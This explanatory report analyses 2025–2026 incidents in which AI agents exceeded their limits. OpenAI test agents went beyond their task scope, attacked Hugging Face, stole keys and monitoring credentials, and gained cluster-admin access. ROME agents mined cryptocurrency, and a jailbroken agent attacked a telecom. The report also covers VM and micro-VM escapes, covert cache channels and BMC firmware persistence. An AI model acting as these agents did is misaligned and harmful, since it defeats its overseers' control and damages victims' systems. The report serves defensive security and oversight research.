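The researchers' account of the agents' motive is more convincing than Hugging Face's because they read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from actions. But the researchers had far more material than they could read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught some errors, expect that others remain, and cannot rule out that the model misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, though they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

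Everyone agrees that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and the transcripts show agents recognising that the attack was out of scope before they joined it. Impossible tasks were a major trigger. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. So for agents trained not to give up, trying to pass a test was enough to lead to cluster-admin access. An agent assigned to repair a stubborn fault on a production cluster might be in a fairly similar position.

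### Inside OpenAI, 19 July

The agents had also been working on OpenAI's systems. On 9 July one of them replaced a trusted container image, the template from which a container starts, with its own version in the package server's store. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. On 13 July agents used another previously unknown flaw to run code on the server and steal the key it uses to sign login tokens.

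The most serious access came six days later, in two separate episodes. In one, agents found that their host machine's kernel had a recent, publicly known flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched. A container on the package server's host shared that kernel, so they could break out of it by adapting a published attack. They had root on that worker node by 15:59 UTC.

In the other case, the agents ran on a different internal model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. They came across the stolen signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in a part of the package server's store that anyone could read, and used them to regain administrator access to the server. OpenAI had dealt with earlier intrusions into the server, but what the earlier agents had left behind was still there.

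OpenAI's report does not clearly separate the two episodes after this point, but it records that agents became cluster-admin in the company's managed Kubernetes service, where a cloud provider runs part of the control plane. The agents started a privileged container and attached a copy of a worker node's disk to it. They also used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

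Agents then used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers, which direct internet traffic to servers, and may have opened part of the research infrastructure to the public internet. Ordinary users of a managed cluster can sometimes have a load balancer created too, but the stolen credentials gave these agents some of the powers of the cloud account, the highest level of access. OpenAI's report does not show that they had the whole account. The barriers at this level were the permissions on the stolen credentials and the separation between research workloads and the passwords used to run the infrastructure.

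OpenAI began to stop the runs five and a half hours after its monitoring tool first raised an alert. Three minutes before OpenAI began stopping them, an agent had retrieved the flag for its own task by developing a working attack of the intended kind.

OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI's investigators had discovered, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

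### Did OpenAI lose control of its compute?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said at a conference in November 2026 that "OpenAI lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", according to Hindustan Times. He said that AI agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face, and then "came back" and took control of a large part of OpenAI too.

Part of this account is well supported. The agents had cluster-admin access, and OpenAI had to rebuild the compromised cluster, its managed Kubernetes environment, a database and the storage systems, which suggests the incident was serious.

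OpenAI has not published how many nodes or GPUs its agents could control on 19 July, so "a big chunk" may be accurate or greatly exaggerated. The company says the incident did not affect customer data or its products. Its report describes no theft of model weights and no training run under the agents' control, although agents did take over some of the systems that ran the evaluation. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) writes of agents "taking over part of OpenAI itself", which is closer to the evidence than "a big chunk".

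"Came back" is also misleading. OpenAI says that the activity on its own infrastructure was not part of the chain that led to Hugging Face, and at least one of the two episodes involved a different model. Still, the later agents used a key that the earlier ones had stolen, so the two events are more closely related than OpenAI suggests by separating them.

Whether OpenAI "lost control" depends on the definition. Hindustan Times cites one from a United Nations scientific panel, under which control is lost when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for several hours, but it could stop them and began to do so the same day. It is less clear that it could have stopped them reliably, because the agents had read the credentials of the monitoring sensors, and a group intent on staying hidden might have tried to use them. OpenAI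 can fairly be said to have lost control of at least one research cluster for part of a day and then regained it.

This judgement is based almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the events of 19 July. Patel points out this gap and considers those events more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. His concern is reasonable, because an agent with cluster-admin rights inside an AI laboratory is close to the models, evaluations and logs that everyone else relies on.

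### ROME: unwanted work on a training system

In a case from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, agents used access they already had. In December 2025, researchers working with the company's ROME model noted that its agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open reverse tunnels, Hindustan Times reports. A reverse tunnel is a connection that a machine behind a firewall opens to an outside server, which can then use it to reach back in.

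*Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' own paper, reports that agents actually mined cryptocurrency, rather than only attempting to, by diverting GPU capacity from training without authorisation. Hindustan Times does not give the number of GPUs used, how long the mining lasted or how much it earned.

*Let It Flow* also describes the training system. One component sends out tasks, a second runs the agents' environments in sandboxes, and a third manages what the model sees. Developers let agents in such a system run code from the start so that they can learn. Mining needs a processor and usually a network connection, and a tunnel needs an outbound connection. Neither requires root on the host or any rights over the cluster, so the case belongs on the lowest rung unless better evidence turns up.

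If a tunnel did open, the barrier that failed was the limit on outgoing traffic. The case is weak evidence that agents in training will seize clusters, but better evidence that an agent can use expensive hardware for purposes nobody requested without first breaking out of any containment.

### Operation Snowball: an agent with a human operator

Unlike in the OpenAI incident, someone intended the intrusion in Operation Snowball. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an AI agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations whose systems ran on its data-centre and cloud infrastructure. The security company Malbear Labs published its findings on 8 November 2026, after it came across a working directory that the attacker had left open on the internet. The directory contained more than 70 session transcripts and the agent's own reports.

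The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The operator had added about 78,000 characters of instructions meant to override the model's safety training, and Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts. After that the operator did little, mostly sending messages such as "Go on" and "Stop", but did choose which part of the network to attack and put three machines off limits. The agent handled setbacks without help. For example, when the provider's security software blocked one of its tools, it wrote a replacement.

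The transcripts show that the agent entered through a flaw in telephone software that the supplier had fixed in August. It then used a flaw publicly catalogued since 2020 to gain root on a host connected to several internal networks. The main failure was late patching. The host's connections made the breach worse, because root there also weakened the separation between the networks. Infosecurity Magazine does not specify whether the host was physical or virtual, and does not report that the agent gained control of the provider's own management systems.

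All of this comes from the attacker's files, and some of it is more reliable than the rest. According to the transcripts, the agent extracted dozens of sets of credentials, private keys and a healthcare organisation's directory of user accounts. The agent also reported gaining access to billing records, about 80 backups of a monitoring system, and what Malbear describes as millions of patient records. Only its own reports support these larger claims, and an agent can easily overstate its success. It is unclear from Malbear's post whether any victim confirmed the claims, what data left the network, and whether the agent breached all 13 organisations.

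Even on a cautious reading, the Snowball case shows that gaining root does not require new vulnerabilities or a swarm of agents. One person with a jailbroken model and a list of old vulnerabilities seems to have been enough. But the case is poor evidence of what agents do without supervision, because a person was also there to say "Stop".

### The cases compared

The numbers in the third column refer to the ladder of access.

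| Case | Route | Highest rung reached | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test environment, 9 July 2026 | Taken: escape from a container; a flaw in the package server then opened the way to the internet | 2, root in a virtual machine | OpenAI, in its later investigation |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Taken, through flaws in data processing, then inherited through exposed and over-privileged credentials | 5, cluster-admin: one cluster in OpenAI's summary, several in Hugging Face's timeline | Hugging Face |
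| OpenAI's research infrastructure, 19 July 2026 | Taken, through a known kernel flaw; inherited, through a key that earlier agents had stolen | 5, cluster-admin, with some powers of 6, the cloud account | OpenAI, after an alert from its monitoring tool |
| ROME, December 2025 | Granted: code execution for training, which the agents also used to mine cryptocurrency | 1, code in a sandbox; no report of root | Researchers working with the model, according to Hindustan Times |
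| Operation Snowball, published November 2026 | Taken, through known flaws, under a human operator | 2 or 3, root on one host (from the agent's own transcripts only) | Malbear Labs, in the attacker's open directory |

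## Containers and virtual machines as barriers

OpenAI's agents broke out of containers in July 2026. One escape left them in a virtual machine behind further network controls, and another gave them a route through the research environment. The access an agent gains by breaking a barrier depends on what is behind it, and common barriers differ a good deal in how much they leave exposed.

### What each barrier leaves exposed

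A container depends entirely on its host's kernel for its isolation. The kernel gives the processes in the container their own view of files, networks and other processes, and limits how much memory and processor time they can use. But these processes still use the same kernel as the rest of the host to open files and send packets, through requests called system calls. If the code that handles a system call contains a flaw, a process may be able to take over the kernel, which would end the separation between containers.

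Such flaws have become cheap to find. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the latest Linux kernel for bugs that let an ordinary user become root. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the agents reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours, and the run produced working exploits for 948 distinct flaws. It cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per flaw. In an early run, human reviewers found that 20 of 200 claimed successes had reached root through an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was supposed to use.

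These exploits ran on a standard desktop system. Containers often block some of the system calls that a desktop user can make, so many of the exploits might not work from inside one, but an agent needs only one that works. When OpenAI finished its scan and manual analysis after ten days, the kernel's maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the main version of Linux, and 299 were being reported and discussed in public. Even an operator who installed every update on the day it appeared would have been exposed to the flaws that were still unfixed.

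AISI hosts SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark for container escape introduced in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026). It has 18 public scenarios of varying difficulty and a private test set, and is meant to help defenders track models' ability to escape containers and choose their sandboxes accordingly. The private set is probably the better guide, since a developer could train a model on the public scenarios, even by accident. The benchmark includes software for running the tests in a virtual machine, presumably so that a model that escapes its container reaches only a disposable machine.

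A user-space kernel puts another program between the container and the host's kernel. The best-known example is Google's gVisor, which answers most system calls itself and passes a much smaller set to the host. To escape, an agent normally has to break gVisor and then find a flaw in the few host functions that gVisor uses. gVisor slows some programs, and others don't run properly because it doesn't implement all of Linux.

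A full virtual machine has its own kernel, which leaves the hypervisor and the emulated devices exposed. Emulated devices are programs on the host that imitate hardware such as a disk or a network card. Linux hosts commonly use KVM, a part of the host's kernel, to run the virtual machine and QEMU, a separate program, to emulate the devices. Each emulated device interprets data that the agent controls, and a mistake in that code can give the agent access to the host.

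Micro VMs, such as those run by Amazon's Firecracker, leave out most emulated devices. The technology news site The Stack reports that the remaining ways out are the hypervisor interface, the emulated storage and networking devices, and the program that manages the virtual machine. It relays the view that micro VMs make escape substantially harder but not impossible.

An agent on its own physical machine shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with other workloads, though it can still reach other machines over the network or through shared storage. If it runs directly on the hardware as root, it can also try to alter the firmware, which a virtual machine would normally hide from it. A dedicated machine therefore protects other workloads well, but the machine itself is poorly protected unless the operator also runs the agent in a virtual machine.

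### Why GPUs widen the exposed surface

AI workloads usually need a GPU, and giving a sandbox access to one creates more ways to escape. A container normally uses the GPU through a driver in the host's kernel. GPU drivers are large and complicated, and they have to process whatever commands the agent's code sends. A flaw in the driver can therefore be as serious as a flaw in the rest of the kernel. A user-space kernel offers less protection for GPU access than for other operations, because it cannot imitate the GPU and has to forward most commands to the real driver.

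In device pass-through, the hypervisor gives a virtual machine a whole physical card. The driver then runs inside the virtual machine, so a flaw in it no longer exposes the host's kernel directly. But the card can read and write the computer's memory without going through the processor, so another hardware component, the input-output memory management unit, must be correctly configured to confine the card to the virtual machine's own memory. The agent can also send commands to the card's firmware, and changes there might still be there when the next user gets the card. If several virtual machines share one card, the host needs extra software to divide it up, and the agent can attack that software too.

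Micro VMs lose part of their advantage when they are given a GPU. They are safer mainly because they have few devices, and a GPU is about the most complicated device an operator could add. Bare metal avoids pass-through by giving the agent the whole host, which is worse. Companies that rent bare-metal clusters for speed have removed the strongest software barrier from the machines that do their most valuable work. It is unclear how much extra risk the GPU adds, because recent tests of agents mostly cover processors, storage and networking.

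### Three escapes from one virtual machine

The security company Trail of Bits, which had preview access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, tested whether an agent could escape an ordinary virtual machine. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the model as trained for exploit development and advanced security research. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) reports setting up a QEMU/KVM virtual machine on his own Linux computer and telling the agent it was in a hacking contest. To win, it had to escape and read a "flag" file on the host.

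Dinaburg updated the host after each of the first two rounds, as the table shows.

| Round | State of the host | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debian 12, an older supported version of Linux, without a recent kernel fix | A kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier, for which the agent wrote its own exploit | The host froze after about an hour |
| 2 | The newest kernel that Debian 12 offered | Two flaws in a networking library: one already public, the other fixed by the library's developers but never marked as a security problem | Escape |
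| 3 | QEMU and the library rebuilt from the latest source code, with only the features Dinaburg needed | Three previously unknown flaws, plus one that Linux developers had fixed but Debian 12 had not | A reliable escape |

Dinaburg counts three escapes, but the first may not count under the rule he gave the agent, because the host crashed before the agent could read the flag. He is certain the exploit would have worked after more revision, and he may well be right. Even a crash is serious on a shared server, because it would stop every other customer's virtual machine.

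Dinaburg gave the agent little help, mainly restarting the computer when the agent froze it. The agent worked alone for about 12 hours at a stretch, abandoned approaches that failed, and wrote small test programs to check its ideas. The restarts still matter because an agent that crashed its host in a data centre would interrupt its own work and might attract attention, although many clusters restart crashed machines automatically.

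The set-up made the task easier in some respects. Dinaburg started the agent on the host and let it connect into the virtual machine, so that it would survive a crash. The agent may therefore have checked directly what software the host was running, which an agent inside the virtual machine would have had to work out. He had also switched off the processor protections against certain hardware flaws. The agent noticed this and tried to exploit it, but found the method too unreliable. It also found a printing service with a known flaw, but one of the host's other defences, a Linux feature that restricts what each program may do, stopped the attack.

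The result comes from one person's computer, and Dinaburg changed the software between rounds, so it gives no success rate. The agent was also told to escape, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would try unasked. But one success is enough to refute the claim that a virtual machine will always contain an agent. The second round is probably the most worrying for ordinary operators, because Dinaburg had installed the updates his supplier offered and the agent still got out through already known flaws.

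### An escape from Firecracker

Dinaburg's test is a reason to prefer micro VMs to QEMU, which contains far more code than a sandbox usually needs, but micro VMs can be escaped too. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that in the autumn of 2026 Paulos Yibelo of the company pwn.ai gained root on the host from inside a Firecracker micro VM.

The flaw was in the part of the host's kernel that handles network packets from virtual machines, not in Firecracker or KVM. A micro VM has its own kernel, but if it has a network connection, the host's kernel still has to process its traffic. Removing emulated devices doesn't remove that code. Changes inside the virtual machine can't fix the flaw, so the operator has to update the host's kernel and restart the host. At the end of October, two major Linux suppliers, SUSE and Ubuntu, were still preparing their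 updates.

Yibelo led the work, so it is weaker evidence about autonomous agents than Dinaburg's test. His team used GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning tool, which pwn.ai said cost under $700. He also ran Firecracker as root without its "jailer", a companion program that removes most of Firecracker's privileges on the host. Production systems are supposed to use the jailer, which would have limited what the exploit could do after it took over the Firecracker process. Amazon said that its cloud services were unaffected. The demonstration therefore shows that a weakened form of this barrier can be broken, but not how much harder it would be to break the recommended form.

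### OpenAI's October disclosure

OpenAI tried similar attacks on its own sandboxes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the company had paused training of its most capable models after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI then had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its research environment, and published the results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The findings have headings such as "Escaping hardened virtual machines" and "Communicating across isolated tasks".

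OpenAI gave the agents source code and configuration details and let them attack isolated copies of its infrastructure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that the agents included some of the company's most capable models, working in parallel. Some tests began with an agent already in full control of its host. An agent in an ordinary training run would have much less help, but a developer looking for weaknesses should test this way.

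Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents escaped from virtual machines to the host, and that OpenAI has since disclosed and fixed flaws in several kinds of virtual machine. This supports Dinaburg's conclusion and extends it to virtual machines that a large laboratory had hardened. Diario TI cautions that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

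The agents also communicated between separate micro VMs on the same host without breaking into anything. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. One agent sent a message by pushing selected data out of the cache, and another read it by timing how long the data took to load again. Only separate hardware fully closes this channel. Researchers had built a similar one between two Amazon virtual machines by 2017. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI had asked the agents to exchange secrets, that it usually pointed them to the channel or supplied a protocol, and that most of the channels were slow. The channel needs a willing agent at each end, so one agent can't use it to read an unsuspecting neighbour's data. It matters more for a group like the one in July, whose strength came from sharing discoveries.

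OpenAI restarted frontier training and internal use of the models on 1 October, eleven days after the incident that led to the pause and three weeks before it published the findings. Agents now train without live internet access in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web where they can practise searching and using applications. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) quotes the company as saying it intends to keep this policy until its safeguards justify wider access. Diario TI points out that the separation is incomplete because staff need some outside connections to run and monitor the experiments.

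In a statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out routes that were difficult to exploit, or easy to exploit but visible to the monitors, and The Hacker News describes several tests in which agents got requests past the firewall. OpenAI's reassurance therefore depends on the monitors as much as on the barriers. OpenAI has made large-scale attacks by its own agents part of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training can go ahead. This is a good practice, although more capable agents might find easy routes that these agents missed.

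### What many attempts do to a small risk

A barrier that nearly always holds can still fail when many agents attack it. If each attempt to escape has a 0.1% chance of success and 1,200 agents make one independent attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. The 0.1% is invented for illustration, but the number of agents is realistic, since Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 on OpenAI's message board in July.

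If each attempt must also get through a second layer of the same strength, and the two layers fail independently, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The chance of at least one success in 1,200 attempts then falls to about 0.12%.

This enormous improvement depends on the layers being independent. The table shows what happens to the same illustrative numbers when they aren't.

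| Arrangement | Chance that at least one of 1,200 agents gets out |
|---|---|
| One layer | 70% |
| Two independent layers | 0.12% |
| Two layers, where breaking the inner one gives a 1 in 10 chance of passing the outer one | 11% |
| Two layers, where one agent that breaks the inner layer lets all the others through to try the outer one | 49% |
| Two layers that the same flaw opens together | 70% |

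If the host's kernel runs both the virtual machine and the firewall around it, an agent that takes over the kernel can also switch off the firewall. Yibelo's flaw was in a kernel of this kind. An operator who puts the firewall on separate equipment keeps a second layer, though perhaps not a fully independent one. The Hacker News reports that in one OpenAI test that began with a compromised host, an agent used a connection the firewall permitted to make an internal service contact an outside address.

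A shared service has a similar effect, because agents that compromised OpenAI's package server also got past the network controls. OpenAI says many research workloads shared a login for that server by design, and in June agents turned it into an administrator's login. Each discovery then helped every agent with the same credential, roughly as in the fourth row of the table.

The attempts aren't independent either, which can help the defender. Copies of one model tend to try the same things. Suppose that one sandbox in a thousand has a flaw the model can find, that every copy would find it there, and that no copy would succeed anywhere else. Then 1,200 attempts on the same sandbox are no more likely to succeed than one, and the risk stays at 0.1%. The real risk is probably between 0.1% and the 70% for independent attempts, because agents vary their approach and, as in July, learn from each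 other's failures. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate it for a real sandbox, so a low escape rate in a few dozen trials should not reassure an operator.

### Whether OpenAI's virtual-machine rule still makes sense

After the July incidents, OpenAI required all workloads in its research container service to run in micro VMs. Its August report sets a general rule that "high-risk or untrusted" model code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Also in August, Dinaburg showed that an agent could escape a virtual machine.

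Dinaburg's result would undermine the rule if OpenAI relied on a virtual machine alone to contain an agent. But the August report says no single control should be assumed fully robust, and it adds separate network restrictions at the sandbox and at the cluster. Dinaburg advises treating capable agents as an "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled attackers who keep trying for a long time. His advice supports adding more layers around the virtual machine and gives no reason to go back to containers alone.

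The rule also makes an attack harder. On 19 July one publicly known kernel flaw was enough to get agents out of a container, whereas in Dinaburg's last round the agent needed four flaws, three of them new. But this difficulty protects an operator only if somebody notices the attack in time, and 12 hours is not very long. The agent was also trying to produce a reusable exploit, which other agents could have used against identical machines in much less time, so a large group might need to do the full search only once.

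A bigger weakness is that the rule protects only the place where OpenAI intends its agents' code to run. The escape of 19 July began in the package server's container, so putting the agents' original sandbox in a better virtual machine would not have prevented it. The Stack similarly argues that the design of the sandbox was not the problem in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has removed the package server from its research container service and promises to isolate, restrict or replace other services the agents can reach. This part of the plan probably matters as much as the virtual machines.

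The rule is therefore a sensible minimum. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed sandboxes as the way to contain models during research. The strength of these sandboxes will depend on routine work such as installing kernel fixes quickly, including those not labelled as security fixes, and keeping valuable credentials off the host. A laboratory could also run the micro VMs for its most capable models on dedicated physical servers. An agent that escaped would then find no other team's work on the machine, but some expensive hardware would sit idle.

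## Firmware and management controllers

An agent that escapes onto a dedicated server won't find other teams' work there, but if it gains root access it may be able to change the server's firmware. Firmware is stored in small memory chips on the main board and in devices such as drives and network cards. Changes to it can survive most of the steps an operator normally takes to clean a machine. The baseboard management controller (BMC) deserves the most attention, because whoever controls it can usually control the rest of the server.

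### A second computer on the board

A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and user accounts. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a conference talk by the founder of the security company runZero, explains that the controller starts as soon as the server has mains power, before any of the host's firmware runs, and keeps running until the server loses that power.

With a single login to a server's BMC, an administrator can view the server's screen, use its keyboard, turn it on or off, choose what it boots from, and update its firmware. According to Moore, some controllers can also read and write part of the host's memory in a way the host's operating system cannot detect.

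Nvidia's security researchers tested what an intruder could do with these powers. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws and nine working exploits in a firmware package that many server makers use. From the BMC, the researchers got a command line on the host without a host password. They also confirmed that they could switch off Secure Boot, which lets only approved software start. Nvidia's DGX H100 servers for AI rely on BMCs too, so the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

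An AI agent is more likely to reach the BMC from the host, because it may have root there but no connection to the management network. Software on the host communicates with the BMC through internal channels, and Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, points out that these channels cannot authenticate the sender. On controllers that run the open-source OpenBMC firmware, Moore found that root on the host gives administrator rights on the BMC unless someone turns on a filter. If the filter is off, an agent with root on a physical host could take control of the BMC without exploiting a flaw.

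In 2019 IBM's engineers found that a hardware feature could give the host full access to the BMC's memory and storage, which AusCERT's *ESB-2019.0834* (2019) describes as breaking the principle that the two are separate "trust domains". Operators can block much of the host's access to the BMC. Moore notes that bare-metal providers disable the main host channel, and an agent inside a virtual machine would normally have to escape it before trying any of this.

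Attackers can also get in over the network if an operator has left the BMC exposed. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet in May 2026. Two belonged to a US provider of bare-metal GPU servers, which fixed the problem after Lava recovered both passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026).

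### What a reinstallation leaves behind

Reinstalling the operating system, even on a new disk, leaves the BMC unchanged because its firmware, settings and accounts are in a separate chip that the installer doesn't write to. The installer also leaves the host's main firmware unchanged. This firmware, called UEFI on most servers, starts the processor and loads the operating system. An attacker who has altered either the BMC or the main firmware can interfere with the new installation the first time it starts.

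Installing clean firmware as well may not remove the infection, because the BMC usually installs its own updates and a compromised controller can fake this. In 2021, researchers found a malicious program called iLOBleed in HPE's controllers. Moore says it simulated its own upgrade while staying in place, and could wipe the host's disks on command. To be sure the firmware is clean, an operator has to write the chip by a route that doesn't depend on the suspect controller, or have separate hardware check the chip's contents.

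OpenAI rebuilt its compromised cluster after the incident of 19 July 2026. Rebuilding is a good remedy when an agent that went out of bounds had root in a virtual machine, but if it had root on a physical host, the operator also needs to check the firmware before anyone uses the machine again.

### From one customer to the next

Bare-metal clouds face the same problem whenever a customer returns a server. A careful handover has four steps:

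1. Wipe: the provider disconnects the server from the old customer's network, erases its disks and deletes the customer's accounts, including any on the BMC.
2. Firmware: the provider compares the firmware with known good copies or rewrites all of it. It also erases the BMC's logs and sets new passwords.
3. Attestation: the server starts on an isolated network and sends a signed report of the firmware and software it started with. If the report does not match what the provider expects, the server stays out of use.
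4. Release: the provider connects the server to the next customer's network and hands over the login.

Rewriting firmware is safer than checking its version number, since a compromised BMC can report a false one. The order also matters. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All* relays Eclypsium's advice to update the BMC's firmware manually and the UEFI firmware through the BMC, but updating through the BMC is safe only if the BMC is already clean. Drives and network cards have their own firmware, which remains untouched if a provider rewrites only the main board's.

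The provider earns nothing from the server during these steps, so it has an incentive to skip the second and third. The next customer would probably not notice if it did.

### Cloudborne

Eclypsium tested whether SoftLayer, a cloud provider IBM bought in 2013, was rewriting its firmware. It gave the name Cloudborne to the weakness it was looking for. Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server and noted its serial numbers. It then made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware, flipping a single bit inside a comment, and added an extra administrator account to the BMC.

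Eclypsium returned the server, then rented others from a different customer account until it got the same machine back. It had picked a data centre with few servers of that type to improve its chances. The extra user account on the BMC was gone, but the flipped bit was still there. The BMC's logs were still there too, and its root password was the same. A new customer could have read traces of what the previous one had done, and a previous customer who knew the password would have had an easier way back in.

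On 25 February 2019, a day before Eclypsium published, IBM (2019) confirmed that on some server models an attacker could overwrite the BMC's firmware, return the server and use the altered firmware against the next customer. IBM said it had found no sign that anyone had done this. It said it would now erase every BMC's logs between customers, generate new passwords and rewrite the firmware, even if the BMC already reported the latest version.

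SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* reports that IBM rated the flaw as low severity. IBM argued that BMCs have little memory and processing power, and that it gave each customer's BMCs a separate private network. Eclypsium, however, scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical.

Eclypsium has the stronger argument about processing power, because a slow controller can still restart, reinstall or permanently disable a fast server. But Eclypsium assigned the 9.3 score itself, and nobody demonstrated a working attack on a later customer. The company's later account of the test is also less precise. *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* says Eclypsium's researchers showed how attackers could implant malicious code through "simple bit-flips or additional IPMI user accounts", but in the original test the flipped bit was harmless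 and the added account did not survive. The test did establish that changed firmware could pass from one customer to the next, which IBM accepted.

### CVE-2024-54085

Attackers have exploited CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC SPx, BMC firmware made by AMI. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the login remotely, according to its entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2024-54085*). It affects version 12 before 12.7 and version 13 before 13.5, and the entry also lists several NetApp products. AMI disclosed the flaw on 11 March 2025 and gave it the maximum severity score of 10, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025).

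On 25 June CISA (2025) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog "based on evidence of active exploitation". Federal civilian agencies had until 16 July to apply the fix or stop using the product. In MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), the formal record of the flaw, CISA assesses that attackers could automate the attack and that it gives them total control of the affected component. The scale of the exploitation is not public. CISA's alert does not name a victim or an attacker, and a copy of the catalogue entry in GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* lists the flaw's use in ransomware as "Unknown".

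Eclypsium's *A Historic First* claims that this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. Eclypsium discovered the flaw and sells protection against such attacks, and CISA's alert does not mention a first. Moore repeats the claim, and it is probably right, but the date of the first catalogue entry is a poor guide to when attacks began. Moore dates the use of BMC flaws for break-ins to 2017 and 2018, and iLOBleed was on servers by about 2020.

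### Signatures and roots of trust

The first defence is signed firmware. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key, and the device installs an update only if the signature is valid. An agent with root can still send the BMC any file, but the BMC should reject any that the manufacturer did not sign.

In practice, many devices fall short of this. TechSpot, reporting on Moore's research, says some systems accept unsigned firmware, and on others an administrator can replace the keys used for the check. Attackers can sometimes install an older version with known flaws. The update process may also be faulty. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-18849* describes one such flaw, which could let someone with administrator access to the BMC run their own code.

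The code that checks signatures must also be trustworthy. A hardware root of trust is a small chip or circuit whose first instructions are fixed when it is made, so software cannot alter them. It checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. A server may need more than one root. TechTarget gives the example of a disk controller, which has its own processor and firmware and may need its own chain of checks.

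### Measured boot, with a two-stage example

Signature checks stop bad firmware from running. Measured boot instead keeps a record of whatever did run. Before each component starts, the one before it calculates the new component's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It sends this measurement to a security chip, commonly a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which updates a register by a fixed rule:

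new value = hash(old value followed by measurement)

Software can only add measurements to this register, so it can't set the register to an arbitrary value. The register resets to zero only when the machine restarts.

A common real hash is 64 characters long, so this example uses a toy version in which every value is a two-digit number. The toy hash is calculated by writing the old value followed by the measurement as one four-digit number, multiplying it by 7, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. Suppose the original first-stage firmware has the measurement 41 and the second-stage loader has 58.

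| What starts | Register after stage 1 | Register after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both originals (41, then 58) | 0041 gives 93 | 9358 gives 31 |
| Stage 1 altered (42, then 58) | 0042 gives 03 | 0358 gives 81 |
| Stage 2 altered (41, then 59) | 0041 gives 93 | 9359 gives 38 |
| Both originals in the wrong order (58, then 41) | 0058 gives 18 | 1841 gives 83 |

In the second row, only the first component has changed, by the smallest possible amount, yet the final value is 81 instead of 31. The operator can check just the final number, because it depends on every stage and on their order.

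The altered first stage could try to hide the change by misreporting the second. It can't remove the 42, because the root of trust recorded that before the first stage ran. But with the toy hash, it could report 37 instead of 58, and 0337 hashes to 31, the expected answer. Real systems use hashes for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a number, and measured boot depends on this.

### Remote attestation and recovery

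Remote attestation is meant to stop an intruder on the host from lying to the operator about the register's value. The operator's server sends the security chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register's value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The operator then compares the value with the one it expects. The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old report. An agent with root on the host can block the report, which should raise suspicion, but it can't forge one unless the chip or its key has been compromised.

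Attestation requires the operator to maintain a list of good values for each model and version, because every legitimate update changes the final value. An operator who gets too many false alarms may start ignoring alarms. Attestation also covers only what the machine measures, so a host's register can hold the expected value while its BMC runs altered firmware, unless the BMC has its own root of trust and measurements.

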